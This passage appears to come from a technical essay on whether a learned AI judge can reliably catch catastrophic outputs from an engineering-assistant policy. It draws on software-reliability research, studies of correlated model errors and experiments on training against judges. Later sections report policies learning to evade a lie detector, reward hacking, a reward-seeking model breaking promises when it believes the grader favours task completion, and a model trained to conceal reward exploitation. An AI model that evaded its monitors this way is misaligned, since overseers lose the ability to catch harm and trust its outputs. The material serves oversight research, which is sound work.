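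The effect is much larger when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, no program fails on 99% of inputs, and only 10% of programs fail on even the hardest inputs. The average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Two programs would then fail together on about 6 inputs in a million, roughly 145 times the rate given by multiplying their individual failure rates, although the correlation between their failures is only about 0.03. A majority vote among five programs would reduce the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude if failures were independent, but in this case it reduces the rate by about two.

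In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

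Some of these shared faults came from the same gap in understanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that the angle formed by three points on a straight line can be either zero or 180 degrees. The specification doesn't explain the shared faults, and neither does a shared classroom, since they occurred at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing may remove individual slips more easily than common misconceptions.

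A policy and a judge do different jobs, so the same request need not be equally hard for both. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the corresponding formula for two components with different patterns of difficulty. It replaces the variance with a covariance:

P(both) = ab + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

For the assistant, θ_A is the chance that the policy's answer to a given request is catastrophic, and θ_B is the chance that the judge would approve a catastrophic answer to that request. Their covariance is negative if requests that are hard for the policy tend to be easy for the judge. The judge then misses fewer catastrophes than we would predict by multiplying the average values of θ_A and θ_B.

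A small group of hard requests is enough to make the two models' failures positively correlated. Suppose 1% of requests concern an unusual type of bridge that neither model understands well. The policy's answer is catastrophic for 1% of these requests and never for any others, so a is 10⁻⁴. The judge would pass 90% of catastrophic answers about the unusual bridges but only about 9% of catastrophic answers to other requests, so b is about 0.1. P(both) is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.9, or 9 × 10⁻⁵. The judge therefore passes 90% of the policy's catastrophic answers, even though the two models fail independently within each group of requests.

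### How often language models make the same mistakes

Many language models learn from similar text, so we would expect them to share misconceptions, as the students did. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford, and of 349 models on another from the company Hugging Face. When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

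Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, by 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on Helm. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for company and other known similarities. Some overlaps have no public explanation. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

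These figures count only questions that both models got wrong, so they measure how often two wrong models give the same wrong answer. A judge's developers also need to know how often both models are wrong, which the figures don't show. Agreement on wrong answers still affects judging. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, that model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it shared with them.

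Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias in judges that read free-form answers. They had 9 models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without a list of correct answers. They measured how alike two models were by their responses to multiple-choice versions of the questions, using

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

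κ measures how much more two models agree than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, so it is zero for unrelated models at any accuracy. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. The correlation between similarity and score, adjusted for the models' actual accuracy, ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, though the small model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the larger one 51%.

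Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty does not seem to explain this trend, since models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but its cause is unknown.

A more capable judge might therefore miss fewer catastrophes in general but share more of the policy's blind spots. With a = 10⁻⁴, a judge with b = 0.3 and independent failures leaves a missed risk of 3 × 10⁻⁵. A judge with b = 0.1 and a normalised correlation of one half leaves 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. The second judge would miss a third as many catastrophes as the first on a general test, but almost twice as many of this policy's catastrophes.

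### Whether a different model family helps

An obvious precaution is to choose a judge from a different developer than the policy's. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Pairs of models assessed the same true and false claims from five datasets. The researchers recorded whether each model said a claim was true and trained probes, which are simple classifiers meant to read the same judgement from the model's activations.

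Using a different model family reduced the correlation between errors, from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. But it hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim. With the first type of probe, the rate fell from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%, and with the second it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

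The formula explains the small effect. About half of the shared errors would have occurred even if the models had been independent, because each was often wrong. Reading activations instead of answers helped more, because the probes were more accurate than the answers, not because their errors were more independent. With the first type of probe, shared errors fell from 13.3% of false claims to 9.1%, but the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0 to 3.7 percentage points. Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

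### Detecting shared errors without labels

Measuring P(both) normally requires people to label the cases on which both models agree. Gorbett and colleagues show that part of it can be measured without labels. They give each model two claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so the error can be detected without knowing which claim is false. If both models accept both claims, they have made the same error. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on the rate of shared errors.

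Suppose two models assess 100 pairs of contradictory claims, each with one true claim and one false, and both models accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the method shows a shared error rate of at least 6%. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim. That model's answers are wrong but consistent, so the method cannot count those pairs.

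In the experiments, the method certified 30% to 78% of the errors that models shared in their answers, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes. For probes the range was 5% to 77%. Gorbett and colleagues also prove that unlabelled verdicts cannot provide a higher lower bound without further assumptions. The only upper bound they provide is the rate at which the models accept the same claim, whether or not it is true, which is useless for showing that a system is safe.

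Developers could apply this to the assistant by asking both the policy and the judge whether a design is safe and, separately, whether it is dangerous. If both models answered yes to both questions, they would share an error, because one of those answers must be wrong. But if a design had a well-hidden flaw, both models would probably say that it is safe and not dangerous. Those answers are consistent, so the shared error would not raise the lower bound on shared errors. A lower bound of zero is therefore no evidence that the policy and the judge fail independently.

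Low confidence may also indicate a shared error. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted, putting first those on which either probe was least certain. With the second type of probe, 23% of the claims in the top tenth of the list were false, compared with 10% of all the accepted claims. Such a ranking would help reviewers decide what to read first, but it would do little to catch catastrophes about which both models are confidently wrong.

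### From common mistakes to rare catastrophes

None of these studies measured how often a policy and a judge fail together on a catastrophe. The models were answering questions or assessing claims, and they were often wrong. The largest set had 14,042 questions, so an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases would have appeared only once or twice. The correlations also cannot be applied directly to catastrophes, because those that Gorbett and colleagues measured averaged 0.25 or more across all their datasets, and the highest possible correlation when a = 10⁻⁴ and b = 0.1 is 0.03.

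The normalised correlation can take any value up to 1, whatever the error rates. It averaged 0.34 for models' answers. If the same value applied to the assistant, P(both) would be 10⁻⁵ + 0.34 × 9 × 10⁻⁵, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵, and the judge would block 59% of catastrophes instead of 90%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that the value stays the same as errors become rarer.

The overlap could be smaller if flaws are easier to spot than to avoid, because a judge that reads a finished design would then have an easier task than the policy that invented it. Goel and colleagues mention this gap between producing and checking an answer but did not measure its effect on similarity. The overlap could also be larger. Gorbett and colleagues, who had both models assess fixed claims, warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges what another has written. Training against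 the judge's verdicts can also concentrate the policy's remaining catastrophes among the cases the judge misses.

The models in these studies were trying to answer correctly, so their shared errors reflect shared ignorance. A deceptive policy that intended harm and could predict the judge's verdicts would instead act only when it expected the judge to pass it. P(both) would then be close to its upper limit even if the two models shared no misconceptions.

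### A second safeguard that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. They had in mind the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main part was a program of about 100,000 lines, too complex for anyone to claim it had no faults. The backup was a much simpler hard-wired system, and either one could shut down the reactor. For the backup, they use the probability that it has any fault at all, instead of how often it fails.

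Call the complex part A and the simple part B, and call B perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters, however long it runs. The argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system never fails. The system can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is perfect does not depend on which emergency arises. Learning that B is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether A will fail this time, so the two probabilities multiply.

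The result is

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, explain the independence with two urns. One contains every emergency that could arise, and the other every program that the developers of B might have written. A draw from one urn doesn't affect a draw from the other. But if both parts have faults, the difficulty of the emergency they both face links their failures.

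Assessors can multiply the two probabilities when they know both, but in practice they have only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. If A fails in testing, for example, they may suspect that its designers misunderstood the requirements and that B's designers did too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes common to both parts. With C at 10⁻⁵, a failure rate of 10⁻³ for A and a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵. If both probabilities were 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but C would keep the total at about 10⁻⁵. Guidance for British civil nuclear plants recommends that assessors claim a probability no lower than 10⁻⁵ for common causes.

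### Why a large learned judge does not qualify

One confirmed failure is enough to show that a judge is imperfect. If a judge is known to miss one catastrophe in ten, the second factor, its probability of being imperfect, is 1. The bound is then 10⁻⁴ × 1, the same as with no judge. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case for an imperfect backup, which is equivalent to the maximum correlation in the earlier table.

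Retraining the judge until it passes every known test would not be enough to show that it is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby expect claims of perfection to rest on extreme simplicity, mathematical proof, or preferably both. A large network is not simple, and a proof would need an exact definition of catastrophe, which the developers lack.

Zhao and colleagues relax the requirement. They point out that a long run without failures cannot distinguish a perfect program from one that fails extremely rarely. They therefore call a program "quasi-perfect" if its failure rate is below some tiny number ε, and the bound becomes

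P(system fails) ≤ ε × P(B is quasi-perfect) + P(A fails) × P(B is not quasi-perfect)

This helps the assistant's developers only if ε is smaller than the policy's rate of catastrophes. To show with 95% confidence that b is below 10⁻⁴, they would need the judge to catch all of about 30,000 catastrophic answers to randomly chosen requests. People would have to invent those answers, and they might leave out the ones that are hardest to recognise, as with any measurement of the judge's sensitivity.

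### What a small verified check can do

Developers could still use a possibly perfect check for part of the problem. Suppose 40% of the assistant's catastrophic suggestions are designs for structures that cannot carry their load. A short program could recalculate the load from the dimensions and reject any design below the legal safety margin. If assessors put the chance of a relevant fault in the program at 1%, the risk from such designs is at most 4 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.01, or 4 × 10⁻⁷, before any allowance for common causes. The program does not examine the other 60% of catastrophes, so their risk stays at 6 × 10⁻⁵ and the total falls from 10⁻⁴ to about 6 × 10⁻⁵. The learned judge may reduce the remaining risk, but the size of that reduction cannot be calculated this way.

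The small program that checks an agent's proofs in Ciliberto and colleagues' scheme is another natural candidate. It can be simple even if the agent is very large, because it only has to verify the proofs that the agent finds.

Such a check is still only as good as the rule it enforces. Littlewood and Rushby describe an American Airlines flight in 1997 on which a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The plane had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor followed its rule exactly and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument screens while they were trying to recover. The probability that a check is perfect covers only faults in carrying out the rule, because how well the rule matches the danger can vary from case to case.

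Connecting the check to the main system can also create a common cause of failure. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault in the computer that controlled fuel transfer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, and it still classed one as working. Littlewood and Rushby recommend checking a property directly tied to safety, such as how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. For the assistant, this would mean checking whether the finished structure can stand rather than whether the policy followed its design procedure. But if the policy and the load checker both relied on the same wrong table of steel strengths, the checker would approve the design even if its program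 had no errors.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Every estimate of a tiny risk depends on an argument, and the argument may have a flaw. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine what this means for disasters that would kill billions of people. A report that puts the probability of a disaster X at one in a billion has actually given the probability on the condition that its own reasoning is sound. The full probability is

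P(X) = P(X | sound)·P(sound) + P(X | flawed)·P(flawed)

In the example, the reasoning has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The probability that the reasoning is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

The evidence suggests that one in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance that a scientific argument is flawed. One analysis of biomedical journals estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Longer arguments have more places to go wrong. A safety study for a particle collider on Long Island used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of one type of disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. If each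 step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error. After the collider had run for five years, other researchers noticed a gap in the study's reasoning, corrected it, and found that the risk was still tiny.

One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall, so allowing for error nearly always raises it. They also allow for error in their own method. Even if there were a 90% chance that it was wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate would be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

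For the assistant, suppose an analysis of the policy and judge puts the missed risk at 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the analysis has overlooked a shared failure, in which case the judge offers no protection and the missed risk is the policy's full 10⁻⁴. The overall probability is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁶

Even if a better estimation method lowered the first figure to 10⁻¹², the total would stay at 10⁻⁶. To bring the second term down to 10⁻⁹, the developers would need to be 99.999% sure the analysis was sound, or have a policy that was safer without the judge.

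Ord and colleagues recommend supporting an estimate with several independent arguments, so that the conclusion survives if one fails. If two unrelated arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the second term falls to 10⁻⁸. But arguments can share failures, just as models can. If half the flaws that could undermine one argument would also undermine the other, the chance that both are flawed is about 0.5%, and the second term is 5 × 10⁻⁷. Two analyses that rely on the same reviewers to recognise a catastrophe could easily overlap that much.

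## When the policy is trained against the judge

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that testers can measure the judge's sensitivity, s, once and reuse it. This works as long as the policy keeps producing the same mix of outputs. Training the policy on the judge's verdicts changes that mix, and s can fall sharply even if the judge is unchanged.

### A catastrophe the judge recognises and one it does not

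Suppose the engineering assistant causes two kinds of catastrophe. The judge flags every plan for explosives but passes every bridge design with a hidden fatal flaw, and it raises no false alarms. The value of s averages over both kinds, so it depends on how often the assistant produces each. The table shows what can happen, per million requests, when developers train the assistant to avoid flags.

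| | Explosives plans | Flawed bridges | True risk, r | Flagged, p | Missed risk | Sensitivity, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| After, flawed bridges untouched | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| After, flawed bridges favoured | 1 | 40 | 41 | 1 | 40 | 2% |

If the developers divide the new p by the old sensitivity, they estimate the true risk at 1.1 per million. That is 10 times too low if training did not change how common the flawed bridges were, and 37 times too low if it made them more common. The assistant became safer in both cases, but p fell much further than r, and the missed risk did not fall at all.

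An idealised model of training shows what decides between the two outcomes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use exponential tilting as a stand-in for reinforcement learning that keeps a policy close to its starting point. If the reward for an output is its usefulness u(y) minus a penalty λ for a flag, the trained policy has the probabilities

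P′(y) = P(y)·e^(u(y) − λC(y)) / Z

where Z makes them add up to one. A penalty of 4.5 makes flagged outputs about 90 times rarer, because e^4.5 ≈ 90. If all answers are equally useful, every unflagged output becomes more likely by the same factor, here less than 0.01%, so the missed risk stays at 10. But if flawed designs look cheaper and therefore earn 1.4 more than other answers, they become e^1.4, or about four, times as common. The judge passes them all, so its penalty does nothing to offset this.

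In a real network, training that changes one output also changes others. An assistant that learns to avoid explosives might become more careful about bridges too, or it might learn only what the judge notices, and both outcomes would earn the same reward under the judge's verdicts.

### Selection by score

Developers apply a mild form of this pressure when they train several policies without the judge and release the one the judge flags least. Suppose one policy produces 50 explosives plans per million requests and no flawed bridge designs, while another produces 20 explosives plans and 60 flawed bridge designs. If the judge catches the explosives plans but misses the flawed designs, the developers would release the second policy, although its true risk is 80 per million and the first policy's is 50.

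When developers select one of n candidate policies, its missed risk is on average at most n times that of a typical candidate. The same limit applies to best-of-n sampling, in which a policy writes n answers and the developers keep the best-scoring one. No answer can become more than n times as likely, so the contract's density bound B is at most n.

A judge that does very well on ordinary outputs can still have misses that a search will find. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research (2022) studied this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They used a language model to continue short story excerpts by one sentence, and trained a classifier to reject any sentence in which a character was injured. On ordinary text, each of four versions of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injuries, so s was about 99.9%. But contractors who searched for misses found one in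 the original version in an average of 20 minutes, or 13 minutes with a tool that suggested changes. After three rounds of training the classifier on such examples, the averages rose to 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it.

The ordinary test did not show this doubling, because all four versions scored almost the same, and it did not show the remaining misses either. A version's sensitivity is zero by construction on a collection of examples that people found by attacking it. Both figures are correct for their own distributions, but a policy under training moves from the ordinary distribution towards the one found by attack.

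Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a score and the quality it stands for come apart. Their judges were reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer. Because human ratings cost too much, a large reward model played the part of the people, and smaller ones learned from its choices. As the researchers selected harder for a small model's score, the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original, the large model's score under best-of-n sampling followed

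R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the small model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000.

Noise explains part of the gap. If a judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, and both follow a bell curve, then half of any gain in the score is noise. This alone would slow the rise in quality but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those the judge learned from, for which its score predicts quality less well.

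### Gradient training

Training by gradient descent has no limit like the n in best-of-n sampling. It adjusts the policy's weights after each batch of verdicts and samples the next outputs from the adjusted policy, so an output that was once extremely rare can become routine. Gao and colleagues found that gradient training also raised the true score at first and then lowered it. A policy with five times as many parameters exploited the judge no more than the smaller one did, though they compared only two sizes.

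In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tracked a judge's error rate during training. They trained language models to add and subtract decimals, and introduced known errors into the program that marked the answers. One version of the program also accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct one. By about step 50 of 500, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, which corresponds to s falling almost to zero. Random errors only delayed learning, because the model could not learn to trigger them.

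A judge's error rate before training was a poor guide to how well the models trained on it would do. A judge program that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, yet the models trained on the one-sided judge did worse.

These errors were planted in a simple task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of natural errors, cites a judge that rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The drop came from the model's strength, not from training against the judge, but training usually makes models stronger too.

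Training does not always make a judge's errors more common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) followed small code-writing models trained on rewards from a standard test suite that passes some wrong programs. The amount of reward for wrong programs stayed flat during training, and the models improved. This matches the middle outcome in the example, where training leaves the missed failures unchanged.

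The judge's size may matter as well. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), language models judged programs written by 8-billion-parameter policies during training. A 4-billion-parameter judge accepted most correct programs, but its approvals were less reliable than a 30-billion-parameter judge's. The result is discouraging for plans that rely on a judge weaker than the policy, though the two judges assessed programs from different policies.

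### Training against a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes the closest experiment to training a policy against a judge of harm. The judge was a lie detector that read a language model's activations. Cundy and Gleave used it to label 65,000 pairs of true and deceptive answers, then trained policies on the labels. A true answer scored 1, a lie that the detector caught scored −1, and a lie that it missed scored 2, because the imagined raters preferred a lie they did not notice to the truth.

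| Training method | Detector's sensitivity during labelling | Share of the policy's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| On the policy's own answers | 57% | 93% |
| On the policy's own answers | 95% | 8% |
| On fixed pairs of answers | 82% | 15% |

If the detector's sensitivity is s, a randomly chosen lie has an expected reward of 2(1 − s) − s, or 2 − 3s. This exceeds the reward of 1 for a true answer only if s is below one third. At a sensitivity of 57%, the expected reward is 0.29, so a policy that lied indiscriminately would have done worse than an honest one. The policy lied anyway because it had learned to produce the lies that the detector missed. From the average sensitivity, the developers could predict only whether a policy that did not adapt to the detector would gain by lying.

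Policies trained on their own answers switched from mostly honest to mostly deceptive when the detector's sensitivity fell below about 70% to 75%. Those trained on fixed pairs changed gradually and never lied as much, probably because they could not try out many lies and see which ones succeeded. With a detector of about 68% sensitivity, a strong penalty for moving away from the original policy brought lying close to zero, while with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies.

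These thresholds come from one dataset and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses, which would raise the sensitivity developers need. They also doubt that developers of the most advanced models could accept such a strong penalty.

### A policy that models its judge

In the cases so far, the policy need not represent the judge, because training reinforces whatever passes. A more capable policy might work out what its judge rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training, and reported the work in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader (the automated process that scores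 it) rewards.

As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same. The researchers separated them by changing what the models believed:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
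3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

The documents had to describe the grader's preference as conflicting with someone else's, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might have assumed that users shared it. The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader.

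In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could only finish its work by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test of honesty showed the same pattern. When the models chose between equally good coding styles, their preference for the grader over other authorities also grew during training, though the increase was small or uncertain on some tasks. Conflicts that did not involve the grader showed little change. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

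A judge's error rates can therefore change without further training against it, because the policy's outputs change when its beliefs about who is judging change. An audit carried out under the honest belief would need a density bound B of almost ten to cover the late model's broken promises under both beliefs.

Højmark and colleagues also explain why reward-seeking may be hard to train away. A model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences scores as well as one that shares the developers' aims, so training does not penalise reward-seeking. Penalising a bad action may only teach the model more about what the grader checks.

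A model can also conceal such an aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replica of a model that researchers had trained to exploit its reward models' biases and to hide that it did so. Because the researchers trained the model to hide this, the example doesn't show how often concealment would arise in ordinary training. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for a policy that actively manipulates its judge, since none of their models could do that.

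### A judge held out of training

As a precaution, developers can train the policy against one judge and measure risk with another whose verdicts never reach the policy. Suppose this held-out judge flags every explosives plan and half of the flawed bridges. In the example's worst case, it would flag 21 outputs per million after training, while the training judge would flag only one. The difference would alert the developers. But if both judges missed the same flaws, as models often do, both would flag one output per million.

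Cundy and Gleave recommend held-out monitoring, and their most deceptive policy offers some support for it. The policy had learned to keep nearly all its lies below the detector's threshold, but many still scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them, with more false alarms.

A held-out judge can become less reliable as developers act on its verdicts. If they discard every policy it flags too often and train another, they are selecting policies by its score. After ten attempts, the risk it misses in the policy they keep could be up to ten times what it misses in a typical attempt. A reward-seeking policy may also recognise the held-out test as another grader and behave accordingly.

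### Fresh audits after each round

Developers could also have people label new outputs after each round of training, and then measure s again or retrain the judge. Egashira and colleagues tested a version of this by replacing the faulty program with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect program once every ten steps was mostly enough when the errors would only have stalled learning. When the errors would have ruined the model's performance, once every ten steps only slowed the decline, and preventing it required the perfect program every second step. In most cases, the faulty program still ended up accepting nearly all wrong answers, so its verdicts were no longer informative even though the checks had protected the policy.

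Gao and colleagues calculated that if developers divided the same total distance d into k rounds and trained a new judge for each, the true score would be β·d·ln k higher than in a single round. Ten rounds would add about 2.3βd, and a hundred would add only twice as much. The calculation assumes that each new judge is as good as the last, which the researchers did not test.

Labels also limit how far a policy can safely move from its starting point. Aouad and colleagues prove for a simplified model that M comparisons between answers can support an average gain in true quality of at most

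σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2qM)})

where σ is the spread in quality, K is the KL divergence from the original policy, and q is the share of answers relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further training can raise the judge's score but not this limit. If q is 1, a K of 10 requires about 11,000 comparisons, and a K of 20 requires about 240 million. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true score followed the predicted curve closely. But these experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, and they measured average quality, not rare failures.

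Fresh audits take even more work when failures are rare. If training has raised the missed risk to 40 per million, an audit of 10,000 unflagged outputs has only a 33% chance of including at least one missed catastrophe. To raise that chance to 95%, reviewers would have to label about 75,000 outputs, which is more than seven months' work for one person after every round. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests judges on generated difficult cases before training begins, which can reveal some errors sooner. The paper notes that an error rate of zero in such a test applies only to the cases tested.

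### A judge that flags what it does not understand

Ziegler and colleagues found that a cautious judge of the kind the Alignment Research Center proposes can cause surprisingly little loss of quality. Their filter rejected any sentence that the classifier scored above roughly 0.2%, which meant rejecting about a quarter of harmless text. People who compared filtered and unfiltered stories still preferred the filtered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

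Stories are a favourable case because a writer can nearly always continue without an injury. An engineer may have only a few workable designs, and the best may be one the judge does not understand. The experiment also does not show how well the strict filter resists a search for misses, because the contractors' tool counted an example as a miss once its score fell below 5%, a much looser threshold than the filter's.

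The strict threshold makes flags useless for estimating risk until training has removed most of the false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 25%, a million harmless outputs produce 250,000 flags, compared with 90 from the explosives plans. Training would teach the assistant to avoid designs that the judge is uncertain about, as the developers want, but it would also favour flawed designs that look familiar. A conservative judge helps when it is uncertain about a catastrophic design, but not when a flaw is well hidden in an ordinary-looking bridge.

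### Telling a benign output from one chosen to look benign

ARC hopes to address this case with mechanistic anomaly detection. An output can look benign to the judge because it is benign, or because the policy selected it to look that way. Both might be equally convincing, but different processes inside the policy would have produced them. If researchers could explain why outputs normally pass, they could look for outputs that pass for another reason. For the assistant, this might mean distinguishing a bridge design that passes because its load calculations are sound from one that passes because the policy chose a flaw the judge would miss.

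According to the Alignment Research Center's June 2026 account, a working method would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward. Many at ARC remain optimistic, according to the same account, but nobody has stated this hope as a precise mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it.

Even a precise version of the method would have to handle outputs that are unusual but harmless. The first sound bridge made of a new material would also pass for a reason that no earlier example shared. Unless developers could recognise that this reason is acceptable, the method would flag every real innovation.

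Training against the judge can also undermine the method's comparison, which needs a set of outputs that pass for the right reason. If the policy learned during training what the judge accepts, its outputs may normally pass because it chose them to look benign. The method would then treat a sabotaged bridge as normal.
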